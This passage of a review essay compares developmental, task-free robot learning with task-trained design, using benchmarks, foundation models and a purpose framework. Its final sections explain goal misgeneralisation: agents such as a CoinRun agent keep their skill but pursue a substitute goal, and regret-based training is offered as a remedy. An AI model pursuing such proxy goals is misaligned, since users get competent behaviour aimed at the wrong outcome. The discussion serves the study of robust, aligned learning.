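*A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) addresses the general difficulty, which it calls the autonomy-alignment problem. A robot that sets its own goals can prepare for situations nobody foresaw, unlike one that pursues only what people have prescribed, but it may waste time or behave in ways its users dislike.

The group had earlier described the aim of open-ended learning as good average performance on goals that the robot will meet later:

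$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\left[R(g)\right]$$

In this formula $\tau(g)$ is a distribution over goals, unrelated to the weight in the mixed reward. If it covers every possible goal in a kitchen, the robot will mostly practice arrangements of objects that nobody will request. A purpose narrows the range by stating what people want the robot to learn, do or avoid, in terms that don't depend on a particular place. For example, the purpose "sort fruit into containers" might become, in one shop, the goal of having bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate.

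In the version revised in April 2025, Baldassarre and colleagues call a purpose that the designer builds into the robot a need, and one that the robot learns a mission. They divide the autonomy-alignment problem into four parts:

- making the robot's needs and missions correspond to what people want;
- deciding which purpose takes priority when several compete;
- turning a general purpose into goals for a particular place;
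- learning the skills to achieve those goals.

A person's purpose and a robot's purpose are aligned when they pick out the same states of the world, but the person and the robot each recognize those states through their own senses. A shopkeeper and a robot given the same instruction to discard rotten fruit can therefore throw away different fruit, because the shopkeeper goes partly by smell and softness, while a robot with only a camera may discard whatever is brown.

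Baldassarre and colleagues also distinguish between wanting one result and wanting a general ability. A user who asks for the fruit to be put away is satisfied if the robot can reliably reach one acceptable arrangement. If the user instead asks it to learn to handle fruit, and will give specific orders later, it needs to be good at as many arrangements as possible. Suppose there are four arrangements, and the robot succeeds at two of them 90% of the time and at the other two 10% of the time. The first standard counts only its best result, 0.9, so training for that standard would never reveal how poorly it does at the other two. The second standard averages all four results, which gives 0.5.

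They illustrate priorities with an imagined household robot. The user asks it to visit smiling people during the day and gives this mission a priority of 10. Recharging is a built-in need with a priority of 2. The robot weighs them by adding

$$U = \pi_{\text{visit}}\,u_{\text{visit}} + \pi_{\text{charge}}\,u_{\text{charge}}$$

where each $\pi$ is a priority and each $u$ is how desirable the current situation is for that purpose. Charging wins only if its utility is more than five times that of visiting, so the robot keeps visiting and risks a flat battery. At night the mission carries no weight, but the robot sometimes disturbs a sleeping person on its way to the charger.

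The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and adds a negative utility for approaching people at night. Charging now needs only 2.5 times the utility of visiting, and the robot has a reason to keep away from the bed. The example is meant to show that a user can correct a mission after seeing its effects. It also shows how easily a plain request goes wrong, since the user needed a second attempt even in a world with one person and one charger.

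### A spoken purpose in simulation

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested part of the framework on a simulated arm surrounded by a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A user could say "learn to manipulate blue objects". A vision program listed the objects in the scene, and a language model chose those relevant to the purpose. The arm began near a relevant object and then explored with equally weighted rewards for three things: reaching situations whose outcome its predictors disagreed about, having the gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and raising that object by at least 5 centimetres.

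The researchers then tested the robot on 24 goals, each given as an image. When the robot had a purpose, it did much better on goals involving the named cube than it did with either of two exploration methods that lacked one. It also learned to place the cube in the correct box, which it had not begun to do with the other methods. It did somewhat worse on the other cube, so a user who changed their mind about the colour would start from a worse position.

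The averages come from only three training runs per condition, except for the main comparison method, which had nine. It is also unclear how much the spoken purpose contributed. The user said "manipulate", and the designers decided that manipulating begins with getting close and lifting. Cartoni and colleagues point out that the robot also improved at pushing and placing, though neither was directly rewarded. But a robot must lift a cube before it can place it in a box, so the lifting reward trained a good part of the placing task. They don't report a version that used the purpose to select objects but left out the two hand-written rewards. That comparison would have separated the effect of the purpose from the effect of the rewards.

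### Selecting, requesting and forbidding

In all these combinations someone still states what is wanted, often after the robot has learned something. Specifying late has an advantage, because people can often recognise a good behaviour that they could not have described. When Olsen and Fowles watched their winners, which had excellent scores, they saw at once that the behaviour was useless. But task-oriented designers can inspect behaviour too, so this is as much a reason to watch any robot closely as to leave out the task.

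Selection takes more work as the repertoire grows. Baldassarre and colleagues list the burden of user feedback as a difficulty, along with inferring a general purpose from a few approved examples. A person who approves a behaviour has usually seen it only a few times, in one room. Anyone watching the herding robots in the simulator, for example, might well have approved them.

A user can request a behaviour only if the robot has learned it or something close to it. Merrick's Lego robots developed dozens of leg movements but no way of walking, so an owner who asked one to cross the room would have had to start training it then. In such a case, leaving the task out of the design delays the specification without making it easier, and the robot's earlier practice may have contributed little.

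An exploring robot needs prohibitions before it begins, because it can break a glass or hit a child on its first day. Baldassarre and colleagues would build rules against harming people into the robot from the start and usually give them high priority. The developmental robot is therefore task-free at most in what it should achieve. Its designer still has to specify what it must not do before knowing which behaviours will emerge, and can misstate a prohibition as easily as a task. The household robot that learned to stay away from people at night would also stay away from someone who had fallen on the way to the bathroom.

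## What the contrast implies for generalisation

The household robot that kept away from a fallen person was following its rule in a situation its owner hadn't considered. Generalisation is competent behaviour in conditions, tasks or bodies that a robot did not meet in training. If the 2005 argument is right, a robot raised without preset tasks should generalise better, because its knowledge isn't limited to one job. Researchers have tested parts of that idea, but a robot can generalise well in one respect and badly in another.

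### Four demands

Suppose a robot has learned to load cups into a dishwasher in one kitchen. Its owner could then demand four different things of it:

- the same task in new conditions, such as loading cups in a darker kitchen with a different worktop;
- a new task of a familiar kind, such as loading plates;
- a task nobody foresaw, such as holding a towel against the door when the dishwasher leaks;
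- the same task with a new body, for example after the owner replaces the gripper with a suction cup.

The two kinds of design lead to different predictions. In the table, $W$ is the surroundings, $k$ is the task, $K$ is the family of tasks people planned for, and $B$ is the body.

| What changes | Task-oriented design | Developmental design |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions ($W$) | Good if people varied them in training | Good in surroundings like those the robot has explored |
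| Task, within a familiar family ($k \in K$) | Good if training covered many related tasks | Quick to learn, but clumsy at first |
| Task, outside that family ($k \notin K$) | Poor, because nothing in training rewarded the necessary knowledge | Fair, if exploration happened to supply that knowledge |
| Body ($B$) | Poor without new data | Poor at first, but the robot can repeat its learning process |

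A robot scored on loading cups is not rewarded for learning how cloth behaves. A robot that explores may have played with a towel, so it has a better chance of dealing with a leak. But it has also spent time on curtains and light switches, so if both robots get the same total practice, the one trained on cups should load them better.

The predictions for a new body rest on evidence that a procedure for learning a self-model often works for many bodies, although each self-model it produces works for only one. Testing the predictions for new tasks requires a different experiment, in which a robot first practises without a task and people choose the tasks afterwards.

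### The REAL competition

*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) likens task-free practice to childhood and later work on set problems to adulthood. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition with these two stages. It ran online for six months, and six of its 75 subscribers became finalists. The organisers concluded that the competition had been very hard.

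*REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, presents programs that did better than chance. The robot was a simulated arm with seven joints and a gripper, facing a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. It practised for 15 million steps, or nearly 21 hours of simulated time, without rewards, goals or any built-in ability to recognise objects. Nobody put back the objects it knocked over. The researchers then set 50 goals, each an arrangement of objects, and gave the robot 50 seconds for each one.

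Each object earned a score that depended on its final distance $d$ from its target:

$$m = e^{-cd}$$

The constant $c$ makes an error of 10 centimetres worth 0.25, and a perfect placement is worth 1.

During practice, the program tried random actions, stored images of the scene before and after each one, and then compressed the images into a few numbers. To reach a goal, it looked for a chain of stored actions leading from the current scene to the desired one. If it found no exact match, it gradually counted less similar scenes as the same. One version also learned to predict which actions would move something, and favoured those during practice.

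These are the average scores with one object, over 30 repetitions:

| What the robot worked with | Random actions in the test | Planning after random practice | Planning after practice that favoured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and a ready-made sweeping movement | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Images and direct control of its joints | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

Practice without a task taught the robot something it could use later. Still, a robot that always left the object 11 centimetres from its target would also score about 0.22. With two objects and the sweeping movement, the robot scored 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions and a maximum of 2.

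Preferring actions that would change the scene added only about 0.01, which could be due to chance given standard errors of 0.005 to 0.007. The ready-made movement made a larger difference. It swept the closed gripper just above the table, so people had already built in knowledge of where interesting things happen. Even then, only about one sweep in six moved the object by more than a centimetre.

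Cartoni and colleagues measured progress against random action, so their results don't show how a robot trained on similar arrangements would have done. A comparison with such a robot would matter more to an owner choosing between the two designs.

### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, compared task-free practice with training on the task in three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged robot, and an arm with six joints and three fingers. Each body had four tasks, such as standing, running or reaching a particular corner.

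An agent practised for up to 2 million steps with one of eight intrinsic rewards. It then had 100,000 steps to learn a task with an extrinsic reward. For comparison, the researchers trained specialists on each task for 2 million steps from the start.

The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the specialists' performance. When agents received exact measurements of the body's state, a network with no earlier practice often did about as well after 100,000 steps as one that had practised. Practice helped more when agents had to work from camera images, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to interpret the images. Rewards for distinct skills did worse overall than rewards for surprise or varied experience.

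Practising longer didn't reliably help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, agents did no better, or did worse, as the task-free phase grew longer. Laskin and colleagues consider this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods. It is a concern for developmental robots, which should keep benefiting from experience over months of running.

The amounts of training make the comparison unusually informative. For a single task, the task-free agent used 2.1 million steps and the specialist 2 million, so the specialist won with slightly less experience. For $n$ tasks on the same body, the totals in millions of steps are

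$$\underbrace{2 + 0.1\,n}_{\text{practice first}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{2\,n}_{\text{specialists}}$$

Four tasks take 2.4 million steps with task-free practice and 8 million with specialists. For a robot that will face many tasks, 40% to 70% of the specialists' performance may be acceptable if it takes only 30% of the experience. But four unpractised networks need only 0.4 million steps in total, and where they perform as well as the practised ones, the 2 million steps of practice have no benefit.

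A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance on the version with camera images. The agent learned a model of how its surroundings responded to its actions. Practice still helped on another benchmark that altered the scenes and disturbed the robot, although the researchers warned that a real robot would need further precautions.

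They also pointed out that the practice and test environments in the original benchmark are almost identical, which makes it easier for such an agent to learn how those environments work. In REAL, the arm's table, objects and physics similarly stayed the same between practice and testing. Both benchmarks therefore mainly test whether an agent can do new tasks in a familiar environment, and provide little evidence of how well it would perform in new conditions or with a new body.

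### Behavioural foundation models

More recent work applies task-free practice to humanoids. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a behavioural foundation model for a simulated human body with 69 motor commands. Such a network trains without particular tasks and can then produce many behaviours on request, with no further training.

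As with rewards for distinct skills, the controller $\pi_z$ has an extra input $z$ that selects a behaviour, but here $z$ is a list of numbers and two other networks give it a meaning. The network $B$ summarises a state of the body, such as a crouch, as a list of numbers. The network $F$ predicts where a behaviour will lead, in a form that can be combined with those summaries. Training makes the product

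$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

indicate how much the body will visit state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The figure is relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data, and later visits count for less. At the same time, the controller learns to choose actions that increase $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

To request a behaviour, a user writes a reward $r$. The program applies it to $n$ stored states and computes

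$$z_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

States that earn a high reward move $z_r$ towards their summaries. For example, the reward could be 1 when the body is moving at walking speed with its left wrist above 1.2 metres, and 0 otherwise. The program then looks for behaviour that visits high-reward states. Computing $z_r$ takes about ten seconds. A user can also request a pose by passing it through $B$.

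This is close to what Blank and colleagues wanted, since the robot learns what its body can do before anyone decides what it should do. But Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained the model on 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours, of people running, dancing and doing everyday activities. The recordings had no labels or motor commands.

A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded states from those the simulated body produces. The controller earns a reward for making the two hard to tell apart, so its full objective is

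$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\, Q(s,a,z)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the expected future reward for resembling the recordings, and $\alpha$ sets how much that resemblance counts.

### What happens without human motion

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 recordings it had not seen in training. They also trained two methods without human motion. One used $F$ and $B$ alone, and the other, METRA, rewarded the agent for developing different skills.

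| Training | Average score on the rewards | Success at reaching poses | Success at following unseen recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ and $B$ alone | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| METRA | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Meta Motivo, with human motion | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| A separate controller for each task | 250 | 98% | 94% |

With $F$ and $B$ alone, the body learned roughly how to stand up but couldn't stay standing. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that the method explored only by adding random noise to its commands, which rarely produces anything useful in a body this complicated.

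METRA's agent fell to the floor and lay still in different positions. This satisfied its diversity objective very well, much like an arm that holds still at 16 distinguishable angles. Limiting the objective to the velocity of the pelvis made the agent move around in different directions instead.

These failures are strong evidence that a general reward for diversity can be too weak to guide learning in a complicated body. Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that every existing method for discovering skills without supervision would fail in the same way, but they tested only METRA this thoroughly. Der and Martius's simulated humanoid had crawled without recordings or a reward, but it had only 18 motors and users could not request a particular behaviour.

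The recordings of human motion also limit what the model can do. On rewards for walking and running upright, it earned 87% of the specialists' score, compared with 48% for crawling and 16% for a handstand. The standard model never matched any of the test's seven sitting or lying poses closely enough to succeed, while the specialists reached all seven every time. It did better on simple rewards for sitting or lying down, at around 70%. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the model performs poorly on movements far from its recordings, including movements on the ground. A larger version reached 66% of the test's poses overall.

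So the model's ability to handle an unforeseen task depends partly on whether people in the recordings did something similar. This is a human bias, but it often suits a human-shaped body. Fifty people compared videos of the model and the specialists, and for the reward tasks they judged the two about equally successful. On these tasks, they found the model's movements more natural in 83% of cases and the specialists' more natural in 4%.

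The recordings also help with vague requests by supplying part of the specification that the user leaves out. Tirinzoni and colleagues defined running as moving faster than a certain speed, without giving a direction or mentioning legs. Meta Motivo ran forwards, probably because most people in the recordings did, while a specialist found an unnatural way to earn the same reward. A designer of a six-legged robot would have to find that part of the specification elsewhere.

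### From simulation to physical humanoids

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) brought the method to a physical robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. They point out that researchers can't simply train humanoids the way they train robot arms, because for humanoids they lack large collections of human-operated robot movements that include the motor commands. They therefore trained their model in simulation, using 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long, adapted to the G1's body.

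To prepare the robot for new conditions, the simulation varied masses, friction, joint positions and centre of gravity. It also pushed the simulated robot and added noise to its sensors. The robot had no preset task, but extra preset penalties discouraged actions that could damage it, such as driving a joint to its limit.

The physical G1 could follow motions, reach poses and pursue rewards without retraining, and it recovered from large disturbances. In simulation, a version with complete information about its body averaged 299 on the reward tasks when tested in the same unvaried simulator in which it had trained. The version for the physical robot, which had less information and faced varied physics, averaged 222, then 207 when tested in a different simulator. Limited information and varied physics together lowered the score far more than the change of simulator did.

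When a request produces poor behaviour, the program can try several values of $z$ in simulation and keep the best, without changing the network. The program can learn a new task this way with little computation, provided that the network already contains something close to the required behaviour.

Later models extend the range of tasks. *P-BFM* (2026) describes BFM-Zero and similar models as unable to perceive the terrain, and aims to add this ability without demonstrations on each kind of ground. *I-BFM* (2026) adds tasks that involve objects. Its model practises without task-specific rewards and learns from two sets of unlabelled recordings, one of walking and similar movement and one of interaction with objects. Users can then write rewards for carrying, pushing or kicking. Meta Motivo could do none of these because it didn't perceive objects and its designers had removed recordings that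 involved them.

*OMG* (2026) identifies another gap: behavioural foundation models mostly store patterns of movement close to the level of motor control. Its system turns language, sound or a person's movements into motions that a robot can follow. Without such a system, a robot may be able to bend and reach but not to interpret the instruction "clear the table".

### Robot foundation models in altered scenes

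Robot foundation models already accept such instructions because they learn from tasks that people have named. This gives them a clear advantage on new combinations of familiar actions and objects, such as the air-fryer task that π0.7 did with coaching. LingBot-VLA was trained on every task in its tests, so the tests don't show how well it handles new tasks.

A high score may not even show that a robot can do a practised task under new conditions. Many models reportedly succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that these scores largely reflect memorised connections between training scenes and actions, rather than an understanding of the instructions or robust behaviour.

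Suppose a bowl stands in the same place in every training episode, and the instruction is always to pick it up. A network can succeed by learning to reach for that place while ignoring both the instruction and the bowl. A test will reveal this only if the tester moves the bowl, or leaves the scene alone and asks for something else.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how far each controller's success rate falls from its own rate in unaltered scenes. This can change which controller looks best. If one controller's success rate drops from 95% to 60% and another's from 70% to 63%, the first has lost 37% of its original success and the second 10%. The second is more robust and also does better in the altered scenes. A buyer needs the absolute figures too, because a controller that fails almost everywhere has little performance to lose.

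Memorisation in LIBERO weakens any claim about performance in new homes that rests on LIBERO scores, but it doesn't prove that a model with more varied training would fail there. It also supports the prediction that a task-trained controller copes with new conditions only if its training forced it to rely on the right information.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A robot that reaches smoothly for an empty patch of table has failed at its task but kept some of its skill. Researchers distinguish between failures where a system becomes incompetent and those where it competently pursues something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls these capability misgeneralisation and goal misgeneralisation.

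Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used Procgen, a collection of games with varied, program-generated levels designed to encourage robust learning. In one game, CoinRun, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

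The score was correct, because it rewarded only the coin. But reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in training, so the agent's experience didn't favour one goal over the other. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) states that goal misgeneralisation occurs when either the training environment lacks variety or a substitute goal matches the intended one in training and separates from it later.

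Better knowledge of the world doesn't necessarily make an agent behave as intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings but evaluates its plans by a mistaken standard. Improving the model makes the agent less clumsy, but may also make it better at achieving the wrong thing. This matters for developmental design because exploration improves a robot's model of its surroundings.

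More varied training can help, as Langosco and colleagues found, but exceptions may be too rare to have enough effect. Suppose the coin is at the end of 990 out of 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs to the end collects it in 99% of levels, while an agent that looks for the coin collects it in all of them. Training that stops within 2 percentage points of the best average could produce either agent.

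*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this usual objective with another. Let $V(\pi, W)$ be the agent's score in level $W$ and $V^*(W)$ the best possible score there. The two objectives are

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_W\left[V(\pi, W)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\pi \max_W \left[V^*(W) - V(\pi, W)\right]$$

The expression on the right measures the agent's regret, or shortfall, on the level where it is largest. The agent that runs to the end has a maximum regret of 1 because it misses the coin completely in some levels, while the agent that looks for the coin has a maximum regret of 0. This difference is now large enough to guide training.

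The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average performance, but not when it approximately minimises maximum regret. In simulated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels learned wrong goals. Regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the solution the theory calls for.

Neither objective can use a distinction that never appears in training. If the coin were at the end of every level, both agents would have zero regret on all of them. People still have to define a range of levels in which the intended goal and its substitutes require different behaviour. The varied masses and friction that Li and colleagues used for the G1 help prepare the robot for unfamiliar physics, but they wouldn't reveal that it had learned "go to the sink" instead of "pick up the cup".

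A developmental robot can't get an intended goal wrong during practice, because it doesn't have one yet. Ambiguity about the goal may return when someone makes a request. Suppose the robot computes $z_r$ from stored states, and it was beside the sink whenever it held a cup. It may then go to the sink even if the owner cares only about the cup. An exploring robot has the advantage that it can separate the two by carrying the cup elsewhere, but an experiment would be needed to show that robots do this often enough to make a difference.

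### Unequal tests

The two kinds of design have rarely had the same amount of experience. The REAL arm practised for nearly 21 hours of simulated time. Meta Motivo had 30 million steps at 30 per second, or about 280 hours, plus 29 hours of human recordings. LingBot-VLA trained on around 20,000 hours of robot data, nearly a thousand times as much as the REAL arm had. An hour of aimless movement isn't equivalent to an hour of skilled demonstration, but the gap is too large to credit LingBot-VLA's abilities to preset tasks alone.

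Robot time also leaves out the work of the people who operated robots or wore motion-capture suits to produce the demonstrations and recordings. Task-free practice saves some of that work, but a comparison that counts only steps or hours misses the saving. On the other hand, Meta Motivo handled all 95 of the test's rewards and poses after one training run, while the specialists had a separate run for each.

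The tests also consist of human tasks. The REAL competition based its arrangements on the idea of tidying a kitchen, and the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark used standing, walking and reaching. Tirinzoni and colleagues chose their 50 poses by hand. Such tests favour systems that learn from people, so a low score doesn't prove that a robot has learned little about its own body.

Drawing goals at random from everything a body can do would remove some of this advantage but create a different one. METRA's agent might do well if many of the goals were ways of lying on the floor. Most owners have no use for such goals, which is a good reason to keep human tasks in a test of practical value. Testing the 2005 claim about what a robot could learn would require both human tasks and randomly drawn goals.

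A fair comparison of identical robots trained with and without preset tasks would also have to give them equal operating time, computing and human help. A third group could divide its time between the two kinds of training. People who had seen none of the training would then choose new tasks, move the robots to unfamiliar rooms and alter the robots' bodies. The researchers would have to report the results of each change separately, because a robot that works well in a new room may still fail with a new gripper.
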